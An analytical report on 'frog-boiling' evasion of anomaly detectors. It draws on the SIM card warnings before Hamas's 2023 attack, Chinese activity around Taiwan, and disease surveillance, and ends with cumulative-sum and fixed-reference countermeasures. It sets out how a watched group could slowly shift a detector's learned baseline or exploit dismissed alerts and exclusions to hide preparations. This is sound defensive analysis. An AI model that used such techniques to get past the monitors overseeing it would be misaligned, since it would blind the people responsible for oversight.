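Hamas had switched on Israeli SIM cards at least twice in 2022. It did so at Passover, when Israeli agencies took it for a drill and no attack followed, according to JNS's *How Israel's brightest minds failed to sound the alarm*. It did so again that autumn, exactly a year before the October 2023 attack. Shin Bet found that its agents had dismissed the 2023 activation because it involved about as many cards as the one in autumn 2022.

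Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* agrees that earlier activations had turned out to be exercises, but describes far more cards this time, over a wider area. If 45 cards was about the same as in 2022, a detector trained on that year would probably have accepted the count. If the activation was much larger and more widespread, a detector that tracked the number of cards in each area might have flagged a change that people explained away. Shin Bet's total deserves more weight because it comes from an official inquiry, but a similar number of cards could still have covered a wider area.

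A baseline saved before Passover 2022 would have flagged the cards in October 2023, but only after raising two false alarms over the earlier activations. Those activations were conspicuous, and Israeli agencies noticed and investigated them, so this was not gradual baseline shifting. They look more like Egypt's exercises before the 1973 war. Hamas may have meant them to accustom the Israelis to such activity, or they may have been drills.

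Even so, two harmless precedents are weak evidence of safety. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a probability from a short record, puts the chance that the next activation will come before an attack at

1 / (k + 2)

after k harmless ones. Two harmless activations give 25%, and ten give about 8%. The rule starts from complete ignorance, which probably overstates the risk, since Hamas had never attacked on anything like this scale. But an observer would have needed a strong prior belief that Hamas didn't want a war to bring the estimate down to a level that justified doing so little. Israel's commanders had that belief.

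### Belief, collection and baseline

According to Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), the military's own summary describes a decades-old "fundamental misunderstanding" of Hamas that led senior officers to underestimate its abilities and intentions. In 2022, military intelligence obtained Hamas's attack plan, which Israelis called "Jericho Wall", but officers didn't think Hamas could carry it out. Dawn (2025) reported that the investigation also found Israel had concentrated on other fronts, such as Hezbollah in Lebanon, and had relied too heavily on "intelligence, barriers, and defensive measures alone". Even a perfect record of Hamas's movements would not have corrected these mistaken beliefs.

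Israel's records of Hamas activity were also incomplete. Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, had tracked senior Hamas leaders for years but deliberately did not monitor lower-ranking commanders or ordinary fighters, so a detector could not have learned their routine. Hamas briefed dozens of operatives on the afternoon of Friday 6 October and hundreds by that evening. Israeli intelligence missed this, and even on 7 October it had no location data from the thousands of phones and radios that the attackers were using inside Israel.

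Senior officers each saw only part of the available information, and the air force commander received no briefing. Investigators thought a single authority with all of it would probably have issued an alert. Officials also kept the warning signs from troops on the border because they feared a visible reaction would reveal to Hamas how Israel had found out.

The main baseline failure was over the SIM cards, because officials used past activations as their standard for what was normal. A less obvious failure was missing how unusual the calm along the fence was on Friday 6 October, after a summer in which Hamas had organised riots there on Fridays. A duty intelligence officer told investigators that he had nothing to put in his daily report, and other commanders used the calm to leave the area. A detector that flagged low counts as well as high ones might have picked out the change. On its own,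 though, one quiet Friday before a holiday would have meant little, and an analyst could easily have dismissed it.

Training had become routine too. Hamas practised openly near the fence, and less than a month before the attack it released a video of its fighters storming a mock Israeli town. Such footage could be propaganda, preparation or both, but propaganda seemed more likely to those who believed Hamas was not seeking a war.

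Belief probably did the most damage of the three, because it determined how officers interpreted everything else. Reports about the SIM cards reached the people whose job was to assess them, and Shin Bet raised the possibility of an attack more than three hours before it began. Better anomaly detection could not have added much at that point, though it might have helped earlier in the day if Israel had collected the data.

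The published findings do not describe any automated detector that had learned to accept Hamas's preparations as normal. People compared the SIM card activations with earlier ones and drew the wrong conclusion. The military has not released its whole investigation, so some software may also have failed in this way. The case does show that a short history of harmless events can make genuine preparations look routine to people who already doubt that an attack is coming, even when their sensors have worked. A model trained on those people's judgements would have had two examples from 2022 of such activations labelled as exercises.

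### Chinese aircraft and ships around Taiwan

Since September 2020, Taiwan's defence ministry has published counts of Chinese military aircraft entering its air defence identification zone, where Taiwan expects foreign aircraft to identify themselves. It now also reports all those it detects around the island. The zone formally includes large parts of mainland China. *2022 in ADIZ Violations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the ministry therefore counts only entries into the smaller area it treats as the zone in practice.

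Entries rose from 972 in 2021 to 1,738 in 2022, then dipped to 1,703 in 2023, according to FPRI's *Breaking the Barrier* (2024). The same study divides Chinese activity since 2020 into five phases, each building on the last. Entries reached a record 3,764 in 2025. CSIS's *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* reports that this was 22.4% more than in 2024, which implies about 3,075 entries that year. Kadidal (2025), in *China sets new records in air-sea operations around Taiwan*, gives 3,615 for 2024, which would make the 2025 increase only about 4%.

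Air activity then fell by half. The ministry detected 2,264 aircraft around the island in the first ten months of 2026, including those outside the zone, compared with 4,569 in the same months of 2025, according to *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026), part of a monthly series from a research project at George Mason University. Every month's total was lower than in the same month of 2025. Some of the quiet periods had likely causes, but these don't explain why the whole year was quieter. Flights almost stopped for 13 days before and during China's annual legislative meetings in late winter, stopped completely during the May summit between the US and Chinese presidents in Beijing, and stopped again for four days in October as a typhoon approached.

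The 29 daily reports up to 29 November add up to 317 aircraft, according to *共軍11月4度聯合警巡 投票日未見共機* (黃, 2026). Without the first report, which covers the last day of October, the total is 285, already enough to make November the busiest month of the year. On one day early in the month the ministry counted 49 aircraft, the highest daily figure of 2026, according to *Taiwán detecta el mayor número de aeronaves de guerra chinas* (ABC Color, 2026). The only day without any aircraft was the day of Taiwan's local elections.

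The number of aircraft fell while the number of warships hardly changed, averaging between 6.4 and 7.7 a day each month from January to October. But coast guard and other government ships became much more common. The ministry counted at most 46 of them a month from January to May, then 110 in June and 165 in October. Since June the Chinese coast guard has also patrolled off Taiwan's east coast, and it had publicised at least seven such patrols by the end of November, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan condemns post-election Chinese coast guard patrol*.

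China also holds large exercises beyond this routine activity. It held major drills after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Taiwan counted 153 aircraft in one day during Joint Sword-2024B in October 2024. Strait Thunder-2025A followed in April 2025 and Justice Mission-2025 at the end of December, with 130 aircraft on the first day of Justice Mission. Reed, Connell and Walberg, in *Creeping Closer*, call Justice Mission the fifth and most significant round of joint exercises since Pelosi's visit. The daily counts for 2026 up to 29 November show nothing on that scale.

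### Commanders' fears about exercises

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, gave the best-known warning about this activity in Honolulu in February 2025. He said the United States was very close to the point where, on any day, "the fig leaf of an exercise could very well hide operational warning" (Taipei Times, 2025). He called the manoeuvres rehearsals for forcing Taiwan to unify with the mainland. Taiwan News reported that he said on another occasion that the erosion of warning "is real" and could leave US forces badly positioned to help defend the island.

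Defense One's *China is rehearsing for war, Indo-Pacific commander says* (2025) reports the figures Paparo used to support his argument. China's summer exercise involved one brigade in 2021, six in 2022 and 42 in 2024. The 2024 exercise also included 150 naval vessels and 200 amphibious assault craft, and troops practised crossing obstacles and moving into fighting in towns.

If those figures are right, the exercise grew about sixfold in one year and sevenfold over the next two. Changes that large would trigger almost any detector, even one retrained every year. Paparo's concern is therefore closer to what happened around Czechoslovakia in 1968 than to a frog-boiling attack. The US would see the forces gather but might not know whether they would stop at an exercise. A large annual exercise also puts troops and ships in place, so China would have fewer preparations left to make before an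 attack, and observers would have less time to notice them.

Paparo suggested artificial intelligence as part of the answer, saying it "would be a very effective tool to suss out that kind of warning", but he didn't name a system that already does this. The tool would need to distinguish an exercise from an attack that starts in the same way. Measuring how unusual the activity is would not be enough, because both would be unusual. The tool would also need evidence of things that an exercise doesn't require, and there is no public example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan from which it could learn the difference.

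Taiwanese officials put more emphasis on a blockade. They believe China is practising for one with military, paramilitary and civilian ships. Joseph Wu, who heads Taiwan's National Security Council, published a map in late October showing more than 30 Chinese navy ships and almost 20 coast guard and other state vessels across the region. He described a simultaneous threat to Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines.

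### Other explanations for the activity

China may have good reasons for these flights and patrols that are unrelated to dulling anyone's attention. The most visible is political signalling. Chinese state media described Justice Mission as partly a response to a US arms sale worth $11.1 billion. The lull during the Beijing summit suggests that China adjusts its flights to suit diplomacy, although Connell and his colleagues warn against inferring intent from timing alone.

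The Jamestown Foundation's *Military Implications of PLA Aircraft Incursions in Taiwan's Airspace 2024* concludes that China increased its flights partly to intensify training, not only to put pressure on Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te. Air University's *Less Politics, More Military* similarly advises analysts to pay attention to routine operations instead of treating every increase as a reaction to political events. Kadidal thinks the deployments show a move away from training and towards readiness for combat. Preparing for a war over Taiwan would require practice near the island in any case.

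A third explanation is that China wants to test deterrence, use up Taiwan's defensive resources and gradually push security boundaries outwards. This comes from an assessment by Taiwan's ruling party, reported in The Hans India's *Chinese military aircraft incursions near Taiwan increased 15-fold in last five years*. The party has a political interest in the matter. The "15-fold" increase in the headline is also unreliable, because the party's yearly series counts entries into the zone up to 2022 but all detected aircraft from 2023.

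China's coast guard patrols come closest to a deliberate attempt to change what counts as normal. Connell and Walberg thought the repeated entries into restricted waters around Kinmen, a Taiwanese island group close to the Chinese coast, were probably meant to make a Chinese presence there routine. But they describe the aim as strengthening China's claim to authority over the water, which requires others to notice the ships. Taiwan rejects the claim, and Raymond Sung, a senior official responsible for its coast guard, said that China could not gain jurisdiction through repeated declarations.

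These motives can operate together, and each could shorten warning time as a by-product, so Paparo's worry doesn't depend on China having planned it. The fall in flights during 2026 is some evidence against a plan to keep observers used to a high level of activity, since China would then have had little reason to halve the number.

### Two baselines for the same sky

The published counts allow a rough test of how much the choice of baseline matters. The table shows entries into the zone, using figures from FPRI for 2021 to 2023, CSIS for 2024 and 2025, and Connell's monthly reports for February to October 2026. The last two columns show each monthly average divided by the previous year's average and by the average for 2021, the first full year of daily figures.

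| Year | Entries | Average per month | Relative to the year before | Relative to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 972 | 81 | – | 1.0 |
| 2022 | 1,738 | 145 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2023 | 1,703 | 142 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 2024 | about 3,075 | 256 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 3,764 | 314 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| 2026 (nine months) | 1,442 | 160 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The year 2026 would look exceptionally quiet against a baseline relearned every year, but twice as busy as normal against one fixed in 2021. Both results are correct. An analyst could use the relearned baseline to check whether something had changed since the previous year, and the fixed one to see how much had changed since 2021. Neither the previous year nor 2021 is a natural choice for what counts as normal. Taiwan had counted only about 380 entries in 2020, according to Taipei Times (2023), so activity had already more than doubled by the time the fixed baseline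 begins.

The increase also came in two large jumps rather than small steps. Entries rose by about 80% in 2022 and again in 2024, with almost no growth in 2023. A detector retrained each year would probably have flagged both jumps and then included each new level in its baseline.

The total number of aircraft gives a more exact comparison. In the first ten months of 2025, the monthly total averaged about 460, with a standard deviation of about 80. A detector using the depot's threshold of 2.6 standard deviations would accept roughly 250 to 670 aircraft a month. It would flag six of the first ten months of 2026, all as too quiet. If it then relearned from those ten months, its range would drop to about 125 to 330, and it would flag nine of the first ten months of 2025 as too busy. Ten months is a small sample, so these limits are approximate, but relearning after a fall clearly makes the detector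 more sensitive to a later increase. A return to 2025 flight levels would raise an alarm in 2027, but would have been accepted as normal at the start of 2026.

Named exercises hardly affect such a baseline, because a single day with 130 aircraft adds only about a third of an aircraft to the year's daily average. The detector would therefore still flag the next exercise, and a person would have to decide what it meant. This fits Paparo's concern and suggests that more frequent retraining is not the main threat to warning around Taiwan.

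A real warning system would also use far more than the number of aircraft. It could watch for changes in fuel and ammunition stockpiles, movements of landing craft and the call-up of reservists, which the public counts don't measure. There is also no known attack that any detector missed. The Taiwan figures can show how different baselines would classify the same activity, but not which one would give a better warning.

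Retraining a baseline is now most likely to lose information about government ships. Their number more than doubled between May and June 2026 and has stayed high since. A detector trained on spring data would have flagged the increase. If the number stays that high until the middle of 2027, a detector with a twelve-month retraining window will classify more than 100 ships a month as normal, and its operator will need an older record to see that such counts were once rare.

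## The argument tested premise by premise

The military and intelligence cases include no confirmed example of a group that shifted a detector's baseline and then acted under its cover. The claim that a watched group could make its preparations look routine therefore rests on an argument with six premises:

1. The detector relearns what is normal from recent observations that nobody has verified.
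2. The group supplies enough of those observations to move the baseline.
3. Each change the group makes stays within the tolerance radius, although the group can't see the radius.
4. The group can keep up the inflated routine for as long as the retraining window requires.
5. Its preparations resemble that routine in every feature the observer watches.
6. No older record, other source or analyst contradicts the new baseline.

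If all six premises hold, the detector will accept the preparations as normal and nobody will correct it. Six independent premises, each with an 80% chance of being true, would all hold only about 26% of the time. But these six are probably not independent. An operator too busy to verify training data is likely to be too busy to consult an old baseline, so careless operators face a higher risk than this calculation suggests.

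### Relearning from unverified observations

Kloft and Laskov note that a detector which updates itself takes in new data "without any verification", and at least one movement model was trained in a similar way. *A Multi-task Deep Learning Architecture for Maritime Surveillance using AIS Data Streams* (2018) presents a model of normal shipping whose designers did not clean the ship tracks before training and acknowledged that the tracks might include abnormal voyages.

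One objection is that operators can check the data before the baseline learns from it. *Trident* (2026) explains that designers of malware detectors often do this by having experts label new files at intervals and retraining the classifier on them. If analysts checked every lorry movement in the same way, the baseline would no longer learn from unverified data.

But experts can't label everything, so these systems often send them the files that look least familiar. Observations from a slow shift stay close to what the detector has already learned, so they would rarely reach an expert. Even if they did, labelling would not help much. A malicious file is already malicious when it arrives, but a lorry that leaves the depot in the sixth week of a slow shift may be carrying ordinary goods, and an honest expert would label the trip harmless.

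For human movement, *Uncertainty-aware Human Mobility Modeling and Anomaly Detection* (2024) names only one large data set with labelled anomalies, the simulated NUMOSIM.

Designers of continuously learning detectors know about the danger. *METANOIA* (2025) describes an intrusion detector that keeps learning so that drift doesn't flood its operators with false alarms. The paper warns that the detector could get worse if it failed to recognise malicious data and retrained on them.

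The premise is false for a fixed baseline, such as the one Xie and colleagues tested. It is plausible for many operational systems, but no public information confirms it.

### Dismissed alerts as training data

A system can also learn unverified lessons from analysts' decisions about its alerts. An analyst dismisses an alert, the system stores the decision, and a model later learns from it that similar activity is harmless. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of computer-security research, reports that training alert filters on analysts' past decisions is common. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) describes the same process in a tool that looks for software flaws. When developers mark an alert as false, the tool stores their answer and retrains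 its filter on it.

An operation can be hidden without small steps. Suppose the depot sends out 60 lorries in each of four separate weeks, and an analyst closes every alert with the note "exercise". The detector's baseline can stay at 40 and the detector can flag the fifth such week, but a filter trained on the notes may close that alert before anyone sees it. The operator would then miss the operation, but this isn't gradual baseline shifting as defined earlier, because the detector flagged all five weeks.

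An analyst has looked at each alert, but these data can still be called unverified because the system applies the analyst's verdict on one event to later ones. Most dismissals are probably correct. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a security centre where 49% of alerts were accurate detections of activity that had a legitimate business reason, while only 0.01% corresponded to real attacks.

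Such verdicts can last for years. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting computer intrusions. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers can add an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore a particular circumstance. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years, and they lasted just as long when the rule was the only one covering a particular method of attack. Maintainers have to add exclusions when false alarms become a nuisance, but no one is responsible for removing them later.

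An exclusion is most dangerous if an adversary can choose to meet its conditions. For example, if a rule in pattern-of-life analysis ignored heavy traffic during announced exercises, the group that announces the exercises would decide when the rule applied.

Automated triage could make the problem worse if an operator used its decisions as training labels. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model read each alert, along with up to 25 of the events behind it, and decided whether an analyst should see it. The model closed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts in which the events it read included part of a real attack. With closures like these as training labels, a third to a half of those 59 alerts would be labeled harmless.

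### Supplying enough of the data

This premise fails for almost any group when there is a single population baseline, because the ceiling ν/(1 − ν) keeps a small contributor from moving the baseline far. However, useful population baselines are rarely that simple. IARPA wants models of normal movement that distinguish times of day, days of the week, weeks of the year and types of people. Each division bases each baseline on fewer people and can increase a group's share of it, as in the earlier example of journeys made in the small hours.

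The ship-tracking model divided the sea into 10-by-10-kilometre cells for its detection stage. Cells on busy routes contain many vessels, but in a design that learned a separate baseline for each cell, a few ships could supply most of the data for a quiet cell.

The group can hide only activity that was already close to the boundary, unless it dominates such a cell. The premise therefore holds clearly only for entity baselines, where the group supplies all the data.

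Even then, a large operation may depend on many entities, each with its own baseline. If it needs 12 of them, and each independently has a 90% chance of shifting its baseline without triggering an alert, the chance that all 12 succeed is only 28%.

### Staying within an unseen tolerance

To plan its steps exactly, the group would need to know which features the observer records, how large the tolerance radius is, how long the retraining window is and whether the detector accepted the previous step. A unit under surveillance normally knows none of this, unlike the attackers in most of the experiments.

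Feedback is especially hard to interpret. The U.S. Army's *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, part of a manual on battlefield deception, includes accurate feedback among its maxims, then describes how good intelligence led to a wrong conclusion. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies pretended to threaten Norway. Decoded German messages showed them that German troops were staying there, and they concluded that the deception had worked. Hitler had kept the troops there because he considered Norway vital regardless of what the Allies did.

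A group that increases its activity and sees no reaction faces the same uncertainty. The detector may have classified the change as normal, or it may have raised an alert that the observer kept quiet, as Israeli officials did the night before the Hamas attack.

The best reply is that the depot can do without some of this knowledge if it shifts its baseline more slowly. With a ten-week window and perfect information, it needs at least 13 weeks to hide an operation of 79 departures. At a quarter of the highest speed the sliding window permits, the shift would take about 50 weeks. Because the depot's counts vary by chance, the detector would raise an alert in about 2.6% of weeks, compared with 1% normally, or roughly one extra alert in a year. An operator could easily attribute that to chance.

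A slower shift takes more resources because the group has to run the inflated routine for longer. Small steps also don't protect the group if a feature it doesn't know about changes only when the operation begins.

### Paying for the routine

To hide its smaller operation, a week of 60 departures, the depot needs a baseline of 47. It would have to send out seven extra lorries a week for ten weeks to fill the window, which makes 70 extra trips to hide an operation that needs only 20 more than usual. Real operations are often delayed, and each week of delay adds another seven trips. If the depot stops sending the extra lorries, the baseline returns to 40 within ten weeks.

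Hiding the larger operation would take far more resources. The 50-week climb would require more than 700 extra trips to hide a week with 39 more departures than usual, and holding the baseline at 66 would then require 26 extra trips a week. These trips would use fuel, spare parts and drivers' hours that the depot might need for the operation itself.

Germany had this difficulty in 1941, when it staged preparations to invade England to hide its build-up against the Soviet Union. The plan, SHARK, called for an airborne unit and eight infantry divisions. According to the U.S. Army manual, the preparations were unbelievable because only five landing barges and ten fishing boats were available to carry the assault force. Planning was also slow, probably because real operations took priority.

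Discipline may be as hard to maintain as the budget. Deception planners try to limit how many people know the plan, sometimes by misleading their own forces. The depot's drivers would therefore have to make hundreds of trips without knowing the real reason. Some might skip trips that seemed pointless, and a supply officer who didn't know the plan might cancel them to save fuel.

A growing routine can also attract attention even when it is publicly explained. *Russia moves more troops westward amid Ukraine tensions* (Isachenkov, 2022) reported that Russia was sending troops from its far east to Belarus for announced exercises. The announcement did not reassure the White House, which was warning that Russia could attack Ukraine at any point, or Britain, which had delivered anti-tank weapons to Ukraine.

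Maintaining the routine takes far fewer extra resources if it is useful in itself. Armed forces need exercises, and a depot may want larger stocks for ordinary reasons. The only extra resources are those spent on activity the group would not otherwise have wanted. The premise is therefore reasonable for an army that trains often, but much less so for a group whose extra activity serves only to shift a baseline.

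### Resembling the routine in every feature

A group that rehearses one part of an operation moves the baseline in only one direction. Let A₁ be the operation's distance from the original baseline in the rehearsed feature, and h its distance in all the other features combined. If the group has moved the baseline by s in the rehearsed feature, the remaining distance is

√((A₁ − s)² + h²)

The distance reaches its minimum, h, when s equals A₁, and rehearsing beyond A₁ makes it grow again. If h is larger than the tolerance radius, no amount of rehearsal in that one feature will hide the operation.

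Suppose the observer records the depot's lorry departures and its deliveries of medical supplies, each in standard deviations from its own average. If the detector flags anything more than 3 from the baseline, its false-alarm rate is about 1%. The operation needs 60 departures and a surge in medical deliveries, each 4 standard deviations above normal, which puts it about 5.7 from the baseline. Even if the depot shifts the lorry baseline to 60, the medical deliveries keep the operation at a distance of 4, so the detector still flags it.

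The relative displacement D would be misleading in this case because it measures progress towards the operation but ignores how far the baseline has strayed from the direct line. D would reach 0.94, although a straight shift towards the operation would need only 0.89.

This protection weakens if the detector combines too many features in one score. With 50 independent features, the radius for a 1% false-alarm rate is about 8.7 standard deviations. A rise of 4 in medical deliveries alone would usually go unnoticed, even if nobody had shifted the baseline. The observer could test each feature separately, but 50 tests at 1% each would produce at least one false alarm in about 40% of weeks. Raising each threshold to about 3.7 standard deviations would bring the combined false-alarm rate back to 1%, and the rise in medical deliveries would still set off an alarm more often than not.

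The choice of features therefore matters at least as much as their number. Stanford and colleagues similarly concluded from neural networks' poor results on NUMOSIM that success depends on carefully chosen features as well as sophisticated models.

The most useful features are those a group can't easily rehearse. In late January, Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia moves blood supplies near Ukraine, adding to U.S. concern, officials say* (2022) cited three US officials who said the Russian build-up now included blood for treating casualties. *US officials* (Bertrand, Liebermann and Chance, 2022) cited two senior defence officials who had seen similar indications. Russia began its full-scale invasion on 24 February.

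Blood is hard to use in a false routine because it comes from donors and keeps for only a few weeks. An army that regularly sent it forward for exercises would waste much of it. Ben Hodges, a retired US general, said in the Reuters report carried by VOA that the supplies did not guarantee an attack, but "you would not execute another attack unless you have that in hand".

Ukraine's defence ministry said that nobody had confirmed the report and that such stories might be part of Russia's information war, according to Euromaidan Press' *Reports about Russian blood supplies on Ukraine border may be psyops*. Even when a sign would be expensive to fake, a rumour of it is easy to invent, so observers need to see the sign themselves or trust whoever did.

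A group can also leave its most revealing preparations until the end, as the US Army manual recommends. The detector may then raise an alarm too late to be useful. A commander can postpone less in a large operation, since hospitals, ammunition and reserves take time to move. A small raid may need almost no visible preparation until the last day.

### Contradiction from other evidence

The final premise looks weak because intelligence services rarely depend on one detector. They also keep archives, intercept messages and recruit informants. A slow rise in lorry traffic does not hide a written order, and analysts could detect the rise itself by comparing current traffic with an old baseline. According to the US Army manual, deception becomes harder as the target gains more channels of information.

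The strongest reply comes from psychology. Heuer argues in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that people fit conflicting information into what they already believe, and that this generally cancels the risk that leaks or uncontrolled sources will expose a deception. The US Army manual adds that deceivers built their plans on the enemy's existing beliefs in 110 of 131 historical cases (84%), though that figure doesn't measure how often they succeeded.

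A deceiver who uses a slow shift must first create the belief to be exploited. But after a year of heavier traffic, an analyst may believe that the depot is just busy, and would then resist new evidence in the way Heuer describes.

The premise is therefore stronger than the group needs. Contradicting evidence can exist, as it did in Israel in 1973 and 2023, provided nobody acts on it in time. Heuer's argument applies only to people. A program that compares this week with a three-year-old baseline will produce the same result whatever its operator believes, but a person still has to decide whether the result matters.

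### A state, an armed organisation and a small cell

The order in which the premises fail varies by group. The table compares a state military, an armed organisation with thousands of members, and a cell of perhaps five to twenty people. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above and on the military cases.

| Premise | State military | Large armed organisation | Small cell |
|---|---|---|---|
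| Detector relearns from unverified data | Depends on the observer | Depends on the observer | Depends on the observer |
| Group supplies enough data | Yes, for its own bases and units | Yes, if the observer tracks its units separately | No, unless the observer tracks its members individually |
| Steps stay within the unseen tolerance | Possible, with patience | Doubtful | Possible, because changes are small |
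| Group can sustain the routine | Usually | Only for cheap activities | Rarely for long |
| Preparations resemble the routine | No, for a major operation | Partly | Often |
| Nothing contradicts the baseline | Unlikely | Depends on how closely others watch | Often, if nobody suspects the cell |

For a state military, the premise likely to fail first is that preparations for an attack will resemble its routine activity. The military can afford years of exercises, and it supplies all the data about its own bases. But a major attack also requires medical supplies, reserves and diplomatic preparations, and making all of these routine would be very expensive. The Soviet evacuation of families before the 1973 war, for example, didn't fit Egypt's exercise.

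A large armed organisation would probably have the most trouble staying within the tolerance, because it has fewer ways than a state to learn what the observer notices and needs many people to change their behaviour together. Israeli agencies noticed both of Hamas's SIM card activations in 2022, but this is weak evidence about what such an organisation could achieve, because Hamas may not have been trying to stay below a threshold.

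For a small cell in a large population, the first premise to fail is that the group supplies enough of the data to shift the baseline. *Uncertainty-aware Human Mobility Modeling and Anomaly Detection* used simulated populations in which between 0.8% and 1.9% of people were anomalous. Even if 1.9% of a population acted as one group, they could move a population baseline by only about 0.02 radii. This obstacle would disappear if the observer kept a separate baseline for each member, but members would still have to sustain a false routine alongside jobs and families. A small cell may also have no reason to shift a baseline, because its few preparations may already fall within the normal range.

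### When nobody intends to deceive

A weaker claim holds even without intent. If a baseline follows recent data, an entity supplies most of those data, and the entity's ordinary growth makes it look more like a dangerous event, the detector will become less able to recognise that event. The entity doesn't have to know the tolerance radius or spend money on a false routine, because the growth covers its own costs. The loss of warning lasts until someone consults an older record or another source.

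This problem also arises in disease surveillance, where there is no adversary. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* describes a widely used detector that compares each day's case count with the counts from the previous seven days. At its usual setting, it raises an alarm if that day's count is more than three standard deviations above the seven-day average.

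Suppose cases rise by the same number, v, every day. The latest count will be 4v above the previous week's average, but the detector's tolerance, three standard deviations of that week's counts, will be about 6.5v. Random variation aside, the detector will never raise an alarm, however steep the rise, because both amounts grow in proportion to v.

A second version of the detector leaves a two-day gap between the baseline and the day under test. *Towards cross-lingual alerting for bursty epidemic events* explains that this gap keeps current data out of the baseline. The gap increases the difference to 6v, which is still too small, but it does help when growth accelerates. If cases grow by 10% a day, only the version with the gap raises an alarm.

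There can be good reasons to use a short baseline. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* tested moving windows of 8 and 12 weeks in Brazil, where a method that needed only a short history was attractive because the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted older health records. But a detector with a short baseline can miss a steady rise that a person would see at once on a chart of the whole season.

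## Ways to detect or limit a slow shift

An operator can detect a slow shift by keeping a fixed reference, an older baseline that stays unchanged while the working baseline moves. The working baseline can still handle sudden events, and the operator uses the fixed reference only to measure how far behaviour has moved in total. Similarly, a person looking at a chart of a whole season notices a steady rise because the early values are still on it.

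### A running total against a fixed reference

Checking each week separately against the fixed reference is slow. If the depot's average has risen by one standard deviation and the radius is three, an alarm takes 43.9 weeks on average, according to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. The cumulative-sum test, a standard tool in factory quality control, needs only 10.4 weeks because it adds up excesses that are too small to matter individually:

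S = max(0, S + x − μ₀ − k)

Here x is the latest observation, μ₀ is the average in the fixed reference and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, all in standard deviations. The total S grows when x is above μ₀ + k and shrinks when x is below that level, but never falls below zero. The test raises an alarm when S passes a limit h. A second total with the signs reversed can detect declines, such as a headquarters going quiet.

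Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best k is half the shift the operator most wants to catch. The common choice of 0.5 therefore suits a shift of one standard deviation, which is five lorries a week at the depot.

Suppose the depot's average rises by one lorry every ten weeks, a drift of 0.02 standard deviations a week, and the operator sets k = 0.5 and h = 5. Without random variation, S stays at zero for 25 weeks because the rise is within the allowance, k. After j more weeks, S is 0.01 × j(j + 1), which first exceeds 5 when j is 22. The alarm comes in week 47, when the average has risen by 0.94 standard deviations, to just under 45 lorries.

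A detector with a 26-week sliding window and a radius of three standard deviations would miss the same drift however long it continued. Its baseline trails the depot's weekly count by only 0.27 standard deviations, and the speed limit derived earlier would allow a drift eleven times as fast. After five years the depot would be sending out 66 lorries a week, and the detector would raise little more than the occasional chance alarm.

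Variation in real counts brings the cumulative-sum alarm forward, because a run of high weeks can push the total over the limit early and low weeks can't take it below zero. Knoth's *xDcusum.arl*, the manual page for a statistical program, reproduces average waits from *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* (Zou, Liu and Wang, 2009). All three versions of the test in the table give a false alarm about once in 1,730 steps. The last column is the drift multiplied by the wait.

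| Drift per week (standard deviations) | Weeks to alarm, k = 0.25 | Weeks to alarm, k = 0.5 | Weeks to alarm, k = 0.75 | Total shift at the alarm, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 231 | 275 | 317 | 0.28 |
| 0.005 | 87 | 99 | 112 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 57 | 62 | 69 | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 23 | 22 | 23 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 1.47 |

Interpolating between the rows gives an average wait of a little under 40 weeks before the alarm for the depot's drift, instead of 47. A slower drift goes unnoticed for longer, but it has moved the average less by the time the alarm comes. Drifting slowly therefore helps a group much less against a fixed reference than against a moving baseline. To hide a week of 60 departures, the depot has to raise its average by seven lorries, or 1.4 standard deviations. At every drift speed up to 0.05, the alarm comes, on average, before the rise is that large.

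### False alarms and old references

SAS Institute's *XCHART Statement* (1999) gives the average interval between false alarms, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, as 930.89 steps for a test that watches only for increases and 465.44 for one that watches both directions. At one step per week, a single depot would have a false alarm about every 18 years with the first test and every nine years with the second. An operator with 10,000 entities would have about 11 false alarms a week with the first and 21 with the second, on top of roughly 100 from the ordinary detector.

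These figures assume that the operator knows the true average. An average from 26 weeks of records has a standard error of about 0.2 standard deviations, so the reference will be at least 0.25 too low for roughly one entity in ten. In the same tables, an error of 0.25 cuts the one-sided interval from 931 weeks to 142. A longer reference period reduces the error but increases the chance that the entity was already changing during that period.

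The test is slightly slower to detect large jumps. It takes 2.6 weeks on average to detect a rise of three standard deviations, while a check on single weeks takes 2.0, so operators often run both.

An alarm also doesn't reliably show when a change began. Dating the start to the week in which S last left zero gives week 26 in the example without random variation, although the depot had been drifting since the first week. An analyst who looked for a cause around week 26 might find nothing and wrongly conclude that there wasn't one.

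The main weakness of a fixed reference is that it goes out of date. If the depot grows permanently to 47 lorries a week because another site has closed, the test will raise an alarm after about six weeks, and about six weeks after each restart. The operator eventually has to move the reference. But a reference that moves whenever someone accepts an explanation for a change is itself a moving baseline, only slower. Three approved increases of four lorries each would take it from 40 to 52. Reviewers can see this drift if the operator also keeps the original reference and shows them the total change from it.

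### Several windows and a trend line

An operator without an agreed reference can compare the recent past with several earlier periods. The table compares the average of the latest 13 weeks with the averages of earlier 13-week blocks, for the same drift of 0.02 standard deviations a week.

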